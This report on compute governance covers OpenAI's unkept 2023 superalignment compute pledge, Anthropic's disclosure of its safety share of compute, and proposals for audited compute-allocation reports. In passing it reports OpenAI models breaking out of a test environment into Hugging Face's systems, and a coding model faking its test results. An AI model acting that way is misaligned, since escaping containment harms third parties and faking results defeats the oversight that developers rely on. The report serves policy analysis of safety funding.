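# Compute governance instruments and funding for AI safety research

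## What compute is and how rules about it could pay for safety research

Compute governance means steering the development of artificial intelligence through rules about computing power. Governments already do this for national security. The United States, for example, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Newer proposals, most from 2025 and 2026, would use such rules to support AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Under some, AI companies would set aside part of their computing power for this research. Others would tax chips or give computing time to researchers at universities and nonprofits.

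### Compute and its units

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. It comes from specialised chips, most famously graphics processing units (GPUs), which are housed by the thousand in data centres. Engineers first built GPUs to render images, and AI researchers began using them around 2010. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms, and developers need skilled people to use all three.

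A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. FLOP counts measure the size of a computing job, and very large training runs take 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. Because new chips do several times the work of old ones in the same time, analysts convert chip counts to a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) bases that conversion on peak operations per second and cautions that real performance may vary.

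A chip's speed determines how many GPU-hours it needs to perform a given number of FLOP. As an illustration, if an H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, it performs 1.44 × 10^18 in an hour, and a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million GPU-hours. A million such chips could do that much arithmetic in just under three days.

Training produces a model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, a language model learns the patterns in a vast body of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it tasks such as solving science problems, writing code and acting as a helpful assistant. Inference means running a trained model, whether for customers or inside the company. A single copy may need only a few dozen chips, but a popular product needs many copies. Sastry and colleagues cite two estimates from before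 the chatbot boom. Google estimated that inference took 60 percent of the energy it used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021, and Amazon estimated 90 percent for its cloud.

### Why compute attracts regulators

The standard form of the argument comes from Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. They first argue that compute strongly affects what AI can do. The compute behind notable AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010, growing about 350 million-fold in 13 years. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from developers buying more chips. They kept buying because more compute reliably produced better models.

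Their second claim is that governments can govern compute, for four reasons. First, compute is hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and OpenAI alone was renting about 75 times as much data-centre capacity, 1.9 gigawatts, by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Second, compute is easy to count, unlike talent, because chips have published specifications and cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour.

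Compute can also be withheld, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. A published algorithm is harder to restrict because it spreads so easily. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Compute is also of interest as a source of funding because chips are physical. A chip busy with one job cannot do another, so any chip time given to safety research is taken from some other project.

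Finally, few firms supply compute. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and relies on lithography machines that only ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Chip design is somewhat less concentrated if one counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, now do a good part of their computing on these chips.

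Sastry and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in using compute to govern AI. Training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. A narrow model, such as one for biology, might be dangerous even if trained with little compute. A regulator's records of who is training which models would be an attractive target for spies, and control over chips could concentrate power. Finding a data centre also does not reveal what its chips are doing.

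These objections apply more to some ways of raising money than to others. A tax on chips only requires counting them, and it can raise revenue even if compute is a poor indicator of danger. A rule that reserves compute for safety research is more vulnerable to the objections, because an inspector has to find out what the chips were used for, which is much harder than counting them.

### Safety research and what it needs

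In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) divides a frontier developer's compute among three uses: capability research to train stronger models and test better methods, safety research to make those models less likely to cause harm, and inference to serve customers. Safety research in this sense includes alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside it) and evaluation (testing it for dangerous abilities or behaviour). All three uses draw on the same chips, so if x, s and i are the shares for capability research, safety research and customer inference, then x + s + i = 1, and each extra point for safety must come from the other two. Good safety work can also make a model more capable, which blurs the line between the two kinds of research and complicates any attempt to publish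 or enforce a safety share.

Researchers outside the companies have a different problem. They may lack compute, money or access to models, and getting one does not necessarily give them the others.

Money pays salaries and normally buys compute too, but in early 2026 it could not always do so. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes on-demand rental capacity as sold out for every type of GPU, with customers unwilling to give up the chips they had. In a market like that, a grant of chip time is worth more than its market price. Sastry and colleagues note that many economists would still favour cash. A recipient with cash can choose between another engineer and another thousand GPU-hours, and chip time achieves little without people who know how to use it.

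Neither cash nor chips will get an outsider access to a company's unreleased models or internal records. The evaluation group METR did gain access to Anthropic in 2026, to assess how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A larger budget would not have changed that. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Granting such access is a decision about confidentiality, which a funding rule would have to address separately.

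### Four routes from a compute rule to safety work

- A company can reserve a share of its own compute for safety research, either by a voluntary pledge or because a law obliges it to. The research then gets chip time inside the company, and no cash changes hands.
- A government can charge a levy on chips, on computing time or on model output. It can spend the proceeds on safety research anywhere, including on salaries.
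- Lawmakers can set a threshold, usually an amount of training compute, and attach a fee or a duty to every developer above it. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, put a reporting duty at 10^26 operations.
- A government, company or charity can grant compute to researchers outside the frontier developers. The US National AI Research Resource, which allots time on shared computers, is an existing scheme of this general kind.

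The routes can work together. Grants need a source of chips or money, which a levy could supply. A threshold determines who a rule covers, but it raises no revenue unless lawmakers add a fee.

### From a share to GPU-hours and dollars

A small percentage of a large company's compute can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. To illustrate with round numbers, a company running a million H100-equivalents for all 8,760 hours of a year would have 8.76 billion GPU-hours to allocate. Five percent of that, the safety share in Gan's starting scenario, is 438 million GPU-hours, or the full-time output of 50,000 chips. At $2 an hour, it would be worth about $876 million.

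Two dollars per GPU-hour is a fair price for 2025 but a low one for late 2026. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, while its computing capacity grew from around 400,000 to around 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If that capacity averaged about a million over the year, OpenAI paid roughly $1.80 per GPU-hour.

Prices have since risen, and the reported price depends on what is measured. SemiAnalysis tracks one-year rental contracts. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of transactions at smaller cloud firms with providers' advertised rates. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives the most recent reading, for 28 November.

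| H100 price measure | Date | Dollars per GPU-hour | Value of 438 million GPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round figure, illustrative | none | 2.00 | $876 million |
| One-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | October 2025 | 1.70 | $745 million |
| One-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | March 2026 | 2.35 | $1.03 billion |
| Transaction index (EconoTimes) | mid-October 2026 | 2.74 | $1.20 billion |
| Median advertised rate (EconoTimes) | mid-October 2026 | 3.53 | $1.55 billion |
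| Implied rental price (EconoTimes) | 28 November 2026 | 2.95 | $1.29 billion |

The same 5 percent is therefore worth between about $750 million and $1.5 billion. The type of chip adds more uncertainty. Nvidia's newer B200 rented for $9.52 an hour in late November, over three times the H100 price, and Epoch AI estimates that chips of the B200's generation made up most of OpenAI's computing power by the end of 2025. GPU-hours are a steadier unit than dollars for a pledge or a legal minimum, though a levy would still collect dollars.

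The size of a percentage commitment also depends on which total it applies to. If half of the company's compute goes to research of all kinds, 5 percent of research compute is 219 million GPU-hours instead of 438 million. The date matters too, because these totals grow quickly. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025. After one more year of growth at that rate, a fixed promise of 438 million GPU-hours a year would fall from 5 percent of a company's compute to 1.25 percent, while a promise of 5 percent would rise to 1.75 billion GPU-hours.

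### Who holds the compute

Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes. Based on the electrical capacity OpenAI has disclosed, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million, or 10 to 15 percent of those running. Anthropic probably had a million or more, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together the three companies had fewer than 4 million, or about 20 to 30 percent of those running.

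It is harder to estimate how much compute the frontier labs at Google and Meta use. The two companies together owned about a third of the world's AI compute, but Google rents much of its share to cloud customers, and Meta uses a lot of its own to choose which posts and advertisements to show people. Epoch AI's first guess is that their frontier labs used about half of what the parent companies owned, or about 15 percent of the world total. The five frontier developers with the most compute therefore probably had less than half of all AI compute. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data, and they are now a year old in a market that tripled in 2025.

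Because of this split, a reserved share and a levy would draw on quite different pools. Five percent of 4 million H100-equivalents is 200,000, which would provide 1.75 billion GPU-hours a year. At the illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $3.5 billion, the most that a 5 percent rule could have drawn from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at their end-2025 size. A levy on all AI chips would have a base several times larger, but firms that train no frontier models would pay much of it, including makers of recommendation systems, biology tools and smaller language models.

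Drafters also have to decide whether a rule counts compute towards its owner or its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other cloud companies. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Those chips would count towards xAI's total if the rule applied to owners, and towards Anthropic's if it applied to users.

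The gap between the two pools may not last. OpenAI and Anthropic together held perhaps 15 to 20 percent of working AI compute at the end of 2025, and both were growing faster than the industry. In a deliberately naive projection by Epoch AI, two companies that start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples would hold about 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent within five. In that case, a levy on every chip and a rule for two companies would cover largely the same machines.

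## OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its compute

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise to reserve compute for safety research. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company announced a new team to work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team, which gave itself four years to solve the problem.

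The plan needed a lot of compute because Leike and Sutskever wanted to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, test whether they could trust it, and then run it at enormous scale. When Filan (2023) asked in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* why OpenAI had chosen 20 percent and not 5 or 80, Leike said the number had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious and small enough that the company could still train frontier models. OpenAI did not base the number on an estimate of how much compute the plan would need.

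The announcement words the promise in two different ways. Just after introducing the team, OpenAI dedicates the compute "to this effort". Further down, it dedicates the compute "over the next four years" to the problem of superintelligence alignment, and adds that it expects "many teams to contribute". The first version seems to promise a fifth of the company's chips to Leike's team. The second commits OpenAI to using compute on the problem but leaves the amount, schedule and choice of teams to the company.

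Leike clarified part of this within weeks, in an interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said that the total covered all the compute OpenAI could already use plus everything it had ordered. He also said that the compute was for the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team", and that a team with more engineering experience might end up using much of it. These qualifications were not widely repeated. Wiblin described the pledge in his introduction to the interview as over 20 percent of OpenAI's computational resources, without mentioning a date.

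### Refused requests and the end of the team

The team lasted about ten months. The main account of its failure is Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, published in Fortune on 21 May 2024 and based on about six anonymous sources who knew the team's work. All of them said the team never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team drew on the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra GPUs, known inside OpenAI as "flex" compute, but the sources said senior managers routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

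The team produced some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. One source said the shortage of compute blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said that it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about chips. Another source said that the team had been short of compute from the start. The first account implies that the pledge depended on Sutskever's standing in the company, and the second that OpenAI never budgeted for it.

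Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Departures continued over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Goldman (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on long-term safety were still at the company in August, and that some of them were doing similar work on other teams.

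The former colleagues may share a grievance, but they had a reason to stay anonymous. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the equity of people who criticised it, though Altman said it had never done so and was changing the paperwork. Leike's public complaint supports their account of a compute shortage, but not their claim about its size.

A more precise figure appeared in April 2026, when Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in the New Yorker. According to Tech Brew, a business technology newsletter, they found that the team got only around 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware. Tech Brew does not give the source of that figure or the date of the total used to calculate it, and the percentage is hard to interpret without that date.

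### OpenAI's replies

After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and promised to keep "elevating our safety work". They emphasized testing models under development more than theoretical work about future ones.

In a July 2024 letter, five US senators asked whether OpenAI still planned to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research and, if not, what percentage it was dedicating. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI was upholding the commitment, so he did not have to give a percentage. He described the commitment as at least 20 percent of the resources OpenAI "had secured", over several years, and said that it had always applied to safety work across the company. Altman made the same point on X, in a post that NDTV reproduced, promising the compute to "safety efforts across the entire company".

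By then the promise had changed in two ways. Altman's post no longer limited the 20 percent to compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) also omitted that limit, paraphrasing Kwon's letter as a promise of 20 percent of the company's computing resources. The purpose had widened from superintelligence alignment to safety in general.

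OpenAI had a fair point about who could use the compute, since the announcement and Leike's interviews had mentioned other teams. Its case for counting all safety work is much weaker. The 2023 announcement described the new team's research as additional to existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. If that work counts towards the 20 percent, OpenAI could meet part of its pledge with things it was already doing.

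OpenAI does not appear to have published a figure since then for the share of its compute that goes to safety research. In August 2026 it did give a figure for a different use of compute for safety, after its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a code-hosting company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out new safeguards, and Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had shifted resources towards safety. The figure for the new monitoring system appears in the title of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This 20 percent is unrelated to the pledge. It is added to the compute used by whatever work OpenAI monitors, so if the system covered a quarter of the company's compute, it would add 5 percent to the total. The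 added compute is also used to supervise particular models, which is useful but is not the research that OpenAI promised in 2023.

### How much 20 percent came to

The pledge referred to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and OpenAI's compute was growing very fast. If its capacity tripled every year, 20 percent of the 2023 stock would be 6.7 percent of OpenAI's total after one year, 2.2 percent after two and 0.7 percent after three.

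That is still a generous reading, because it gives safety research the same chips for all four years. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years with the bulk in the fourth. The last two readings treat 20 percent as the total for all four years. If S is the number of chips in the 2023 stock, 20 percent each year comes to 0.8S chip-years over the four years, and a single total of 20 percent comes to 0.2S. If the stock triples each year, the whole company has S + 3S + 9S + 27S = 40S chip-years.

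| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all four years' compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% of whatever the company is running | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 stock, every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 20% of the 2023 stock in total, spread evenly | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 20% of the 2023 stock in total, 17 points of it in year 4 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

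The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 40 over the four years. The senators described the pledge as the top row does, and most people probably understood it that way, but the words "secured to date" rule out that reading.

OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, puts it at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Twenty percent of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2 percent of the 2025 figure. Computing power grew faster, roughly quadrupling each year, so 20 percent of the 2023 total was about 1.25 percent of the 2025 total.

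Counting purchase orders as secured compute raises the estimate. If OpenAI had already ordered everything it was running by the end of 2024, 20 percent of its secured compute was 0.12 gigawatts, about 6 percent of its 2025 capacity. OpenAI's announcement did not give the total, so outsiders cannot tell where in this range the pledge fell.

The same arithmetic applies to the New Yorker's figure. If the team got 1 to 2 percent of the compute OpenAI had in mid-2023, it got well under the 5 percent a year that an even spread over four years would require. If the figure is instead a share of OpenAI's compute in mid-2024, when capacity might have tripled, it equals 3 to 6 percent of the 2023 total, and OpenAI may have been roughly on schedule. Even 1 to 2 percent of the 2023 total would fit a schedule that left most of the compute for the last year. The four years run until July 2027, so on the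 most literal reading OpenAI has not yet broken its promise. But it refused many requests from the team that was meant to lead the work and then disbanded it, which is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the announcement.

### Whether the team could have used it

A more sympathetic explanation for the low share is that a team of this size could not have used much more compute. Leike told Filan in July 2023 that the team had about 20 people, might have 30 by the end of the year, and would probably not pass a hundred within the four years. He said OpenAI did not know how much compute the work would take, adding, "Maybe we need much less". He told Wiblin that no existing alignment method was really ready to run at scale.

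Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at about 384,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. Assuming fourfold growth that year, a rough estimate for the end of 2023 is 96,000, and 20 percent of that is about 19,000. Each of 25 people would have had nearly 800 H100-equivalents running continuously. At Epoch AI's figure of roughly $3 an hour for one-year H100 rentals in 2023, the whole allocation would have cost about $500 million a year. It is quite plausible that 25 people with immature methods could not have used that much compute well in their first year.

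But this does not explain why managers refused the team's requests. A team with more chips than it could use would not keep asking for more, and Kahn's sources said that the team was asking while its total was still far below 20 percent. Managers may have thought that the particular proposals were weak or that other projects had a better claim. Either would be an ordinary reason to refuse a budget request, but the compute was reserved so that safety research would not have to compete with other projects every quarter. Leike had also expected other teams to use some of the compute, so the size of his own team did not strictly limit how much could be used.

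The argument does support a slower start. OpenAI could have promised 2 percent in the first year and more as methods matured, with a written date for each increase. That would have been easier for a new team to manage, and outsiders could have checked each year whether OpenAI was keeping its promise.

### Terms a compute commitment must specify

Most of the dispute comes from things that OpenAI left out of two sentences. A compute commitment needs at least these terms:

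| Term | What OpenAI said in 2023 | What it left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | Compute "secured to date" | Its size in chips or GPU-hours |
| Schedule | Over four years | How much in each year |
| Eligible work | Superintelligence alignment | Where this ends and product safety begins |
| Users | The new team, with "many teams" contributing | Who divides the compute among them |
| Quality and priority | Nothing | The age of the chips, and whether other projects can take them back |
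| Verification | Nothing | Who measures the spending and who sees the result |
| Breach | Nothing | What OpenAI owes if it falls short |

OpenAI's total compute is itself hard to define. Epoch AI estimated it for the end of 2024 using two methods, which gave 384,000 and 506,000 H100-equivalents. Chips that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own customers might add up to 25 percent, and it is debatable whether they count as OpenAI's. A company could shrink its obligation by choosing the narrower definition.

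Chip quality and priority of access are easy to overlook. Old chips can be less useful than new ones even when both are counted in H100-equivalents, because the conversion leaves out differences in memory and networking that matter for large experiments. Chips are also less useful for a long training run if a product team can reclaim them during a busy week.

A workable version of the pledge might have required OpenAI to each quarter set aside a stated percentage of the H100-equivalent GPU-hours it used in the previous quarter. These hours would be on chips of the same average age as the rest of its fleet and would go to a published list of research areas. Unused hours would carry over for a year, giving a small team time to grow enough to use them. An outside auditor would report the result, and OpenAI would make up any shortfall in the next quarter. A percentage far below 20 could still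 deliver more compute than the original pledge. At a steady 3 percent, safety research would get 1.2 × S chip-years over the four years in the table, against 0.8 × S for 20 percent of the 2023 stock every year.

The terms a company is least likely to volunteer are how its pledge will be verified and what happens if it breaks the pledge. Only employees could compare OpenAI's promise with its budget, and their exit agreements discouraged them from talking. The senators could question the company but had no figures to check its answer against. Regular publication of compute shares would have given them some, and a legal minimum would have given a regulator grounds to act on a shortfall.

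## Publishing the share of compute that goes to safety research

In September 2026 Anthropic published the kind of figure that the senators had wanted from OpenAI, estimating that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development (R&D) between 13 and 20 July had gone to safety research. Alongside the estimate, it released measurements of how much AI research AI now does and how well people oversee AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Days earlier its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on leading developers to slow down together. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company describing compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

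### What the 6 percent covers

The percentage is a share of R&D compute, which excludes the chips that answer customers' requests. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic considers the estimate conservative. The estimate leaves out safety work that also made models more capable, as well as the compute that runs Anthropic's safety classifiers, the models that screen for misuse.

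One week is a short sample, and a large training run can occupy much of a company's chips for longer. If Anthropic's safety compute had stayed constant while its other research compute fell by a third, the share would have risen from 6 percent to almost 9 without anyone doing more safety research.

Anthropic also gave a figure of 12 percent, but press accounts disagree about what it measures. IT之家's more detailed account describes it as the safety share within AI-driven research, which would mean that AI-driven research devoted about twice as large a share to safety as the company's research overall. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as the share of all R&D compute that went to AI-driven research, in which case it does not measure safety work. AI-driven research is growing fast, and Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led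 about 26 percent of the company's R&D work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

Converting the 6 percent into dollars requires knowing the company's spending. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $770 million a week. If half of this paid for R&D, a 6 percent share for safety research would be about $23 million a week, or $1.2 billion a year. That is 3 percent of the whole bill. By comparison, Anthropic's entire compute bill for 2023 was $433 million.

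Anthropic adds that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so a compute share is a poor guide to overall effort. For example, a company might have 20 percent of its researchers working on safety, each using a quarter as much compute as a colleague working on capabilities. The safety share of research compute would then be (0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8), or 5.9 percent.

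Safety researchers who use little compute may still need more. They plan their experiments around the chips they expect to get, and a former colleague of OpenAI's superalignment team said that a shortage of compute had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. A company could help outsiders tell whether low use reflects low need or a shortage by also publishing how many people work on safety and how much compute they requested but did not get.

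OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published a comparable share. OpenAI has released other measurements of its research. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), for example, describes researchers running more experiments and giving coding agents harder tasks. Outsiders have made progress only on estimating total compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers five frontier developers, but its estimates combine research, training and inference.

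### How verified disclosures would work

Anthropic describes its measurements as prototypes and says that comparing companies would require a common method and independent verification. The AI Futures Project, a group best known for forecasting AI development, proposed both in November 2026. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposed that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that third-party auditors check the reports. A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026) worked out a procedure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Their main aim is pacing, or deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given capability, but the same reports would contain much of the information needed to calculate a safety share.

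The procedure has six parts:

1. The company logs every job it runs and the GPU-hours each one uses. For a research job, it records the owner, the type of chip, the code and datasets, and any other jobs or agents that the job started. For inference, it records the model, the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) and whether the output feeds into training.
2. It converts hours on different chips into one unit, such as the H100-equivalent.
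3. It sorts the jobs into capability work and everything else, using a mixture of AI and human reviewers. A job with any positive effect on capabilities counts as capability work, even if it also improves safety.
4. It estimates how much compute sat idle, including spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use.
5. It publishes the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks. The report also gives the method, the chip-conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It describes perhaps 30 non-capability projects, drawn at random in proportion to their compute.
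6. An independent auditor verifies the report.

Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry a penalty. They would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that large developers must publish under SB 53, a 2025 California law. Later they would move it to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation with stronger penalties. They expect this to prompt a lot of internal checking, because chief executives and boards would want to be sure they were not making false statements.

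In Lifland's account, the auditor must confirm that the compute it can see went where the company claims and that there is no other compute. The audit therefore needs an inventory of chips as well as a log of jobs. Outside assessors already work inside OpenAI and Anthropic, though on other questions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. At Anthropic, METR agreed to let the company redact non-public information, but kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on what the company had removed. A compute auditor could work under similar terms. The company could keep the job logs confidential and publish the percentages, which would reveal much less about its methods.

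Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with a made-up company:

| Use of compute | Share of all compute |
| --- | --- |
| Capability R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Non-capability R&D | 4% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% |

They describe the 2 percent as part of serving customers, but the shares add up to 100 percent only if it is a separate category. Adding the 2 percent to capability R&D gives 66 percent, their headline figure for capabilities.

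If all the non-capability R&D is safety research, this company could truthfully report several different safety shares. It uses 4 percent of its total compute for safety research, or 8 percent if the classifiers count. Without the classifiers, safety research is 5.9 percent of R&D compute (4 out of 68), almost exactly Anthropic's figure. If each company chose its own total, a reader could easily rank them in the wrong order, so a common format would be useful even before anyone audits the numbers.

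### How accurate the figures would be

Companies could game these reports, and Dean and Larsen consider the basic procedure too weak to verify a slowdown. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even under strong pressure to mislead. In a blog version of the proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), they add that they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

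A 6 percent error would matter little for capability research, which takes up 66 percent of compute in the example, but it could make a reported safety share too unreliable to use. If the 6 percent refers to all of a company's compute, the possible error is larger than the 4 percent that goes to non-capability R&D, and a company reporting 4 percent might in the worst case be using no compute for such work. Anyone using the disclosures to check a safety commitment would need to examine that small category much more closely than the rest.

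The random sample of projects would help reveal mislabelling. If a tenth of the compute in the non-capability category were mislabelled, a sample of 30 projects would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only 2 percent were mislabelled, the chance would be about 45 percent. A reader would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from its description, which is often difficult.

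### Research that improves both safety and capability

A project that stops a coding model from faking its test results makes the model more honest, but also more useful to the programmers who pay for it. Training models on human ratings of their answers is similarly hard to classify as safety research. Researchers developed the technique partly to align AI with what people want, and companies then used it to turn language models into popular chatbots.

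OpenAI's plan to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is a much larger case. OpenAI points out that such a system could also do safety or alignment research. Training it would clearly be capability research, but the company could reasonably classify some of its later work as safety research. The log would have to classify each job by what the system was working on, since the same model might be used both for alignment research and for developing better training algorithms.

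Dean and Larsen would count the training in all three cases as capability work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, defend this kind of caution. They want a definition that reasonable experts would apply in mostly the same way, and that still slows AI progress when companies reframe their projects to fit it. They reject counting everything an AI company does as capability work, although this would meet both requirements, because companies should be able to use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because public access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. They instead exclude some kinds of work but treat doubtful cases as capability research. They do not worry much about projects that use very little compute.

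This makes sense for pacing, since wrongly exempting a large project does more damage than wrongly including a harmless one. It works less well as a measure of support for safety. A company under pressure to raise its safety share would have a reason to prefer narrow projects that count over mixed projects that don't, even when the mixed projects would reduce risk more. The non-capability category also includes some narrow product development, so part of it may have nothing to do with safety.

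Reporting mixed work separately would solve part of the problem. If a company spent 6 percent of its R&D compute on pure safety research and 10 percent on mixed work, readers would know that the safety share was between 6 and 16 percent, and they could debate which mixed projects to count. Anthropic's 6 percent is the lower end of such a range, and outsiders cannot tell how wide the range is without a figure for mixed work.

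### Counting publications instead

Outsiders can estimate a company's safety share by counting what it publishes. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. Finke used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else, then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time. The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic.

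The drop at Anthropic surprised Finke, who suggested that the company might be publishing more about its products. Commenters explained the drop differently, pointing out that Anthropic puts much of its safety work on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not included. The comparison with DeepMind is also skewed, because DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to language models, which lowers its safety share.

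Frontier developers often publish safety work but rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so publication counts can make safety look like a much larger part of a company's research than it is. Suppose a company completes 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects, and publishes 8 of the safety projects and 12 of the capability projects. Safety is 10 percent of its projects but 40 percent of its publications. Safety's share of publications would also change if the company changed what it keeps secret, even if its research priorities stayed the same.

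Finke acknowledges that the link between this measure and what people care about is doubtful, and that a short blog post counts as much as a major study. Even an unaudited compute share is better evidence of the size of a company's effort. Publications are still useful because outsiders can read them and judge the quality of the research, which they can't do from a percentage. One commenter argued that none of the companies' safety work could prevent a catastrophe. If so, a higher share of compute or publications would be worth little.

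### Whether disclosure leads to funding

Publishing a share does not in itself move compute to safety research. Larsen and Dean hope that verified reports could start a "race to the top", since rivals and the public could trust a company's claim to be holding back. Companies might similarly compete to raise their share of safety research if customers, employees or investors preferred those with a higher one. There is little sign of this so far. By early December 2026, eleven weeks after Anthropic's report, no competitor appeared to have published a figure to compare with its 6 percent.

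That is not much time, but companies also have little incentive to publish. Six percent sounds low, and a company that publishes it invites criticism that rivals that publish nothing avoid. A published figure might also become a norm, and companies that devote more compute to safety could then feel comfortable cutting back.

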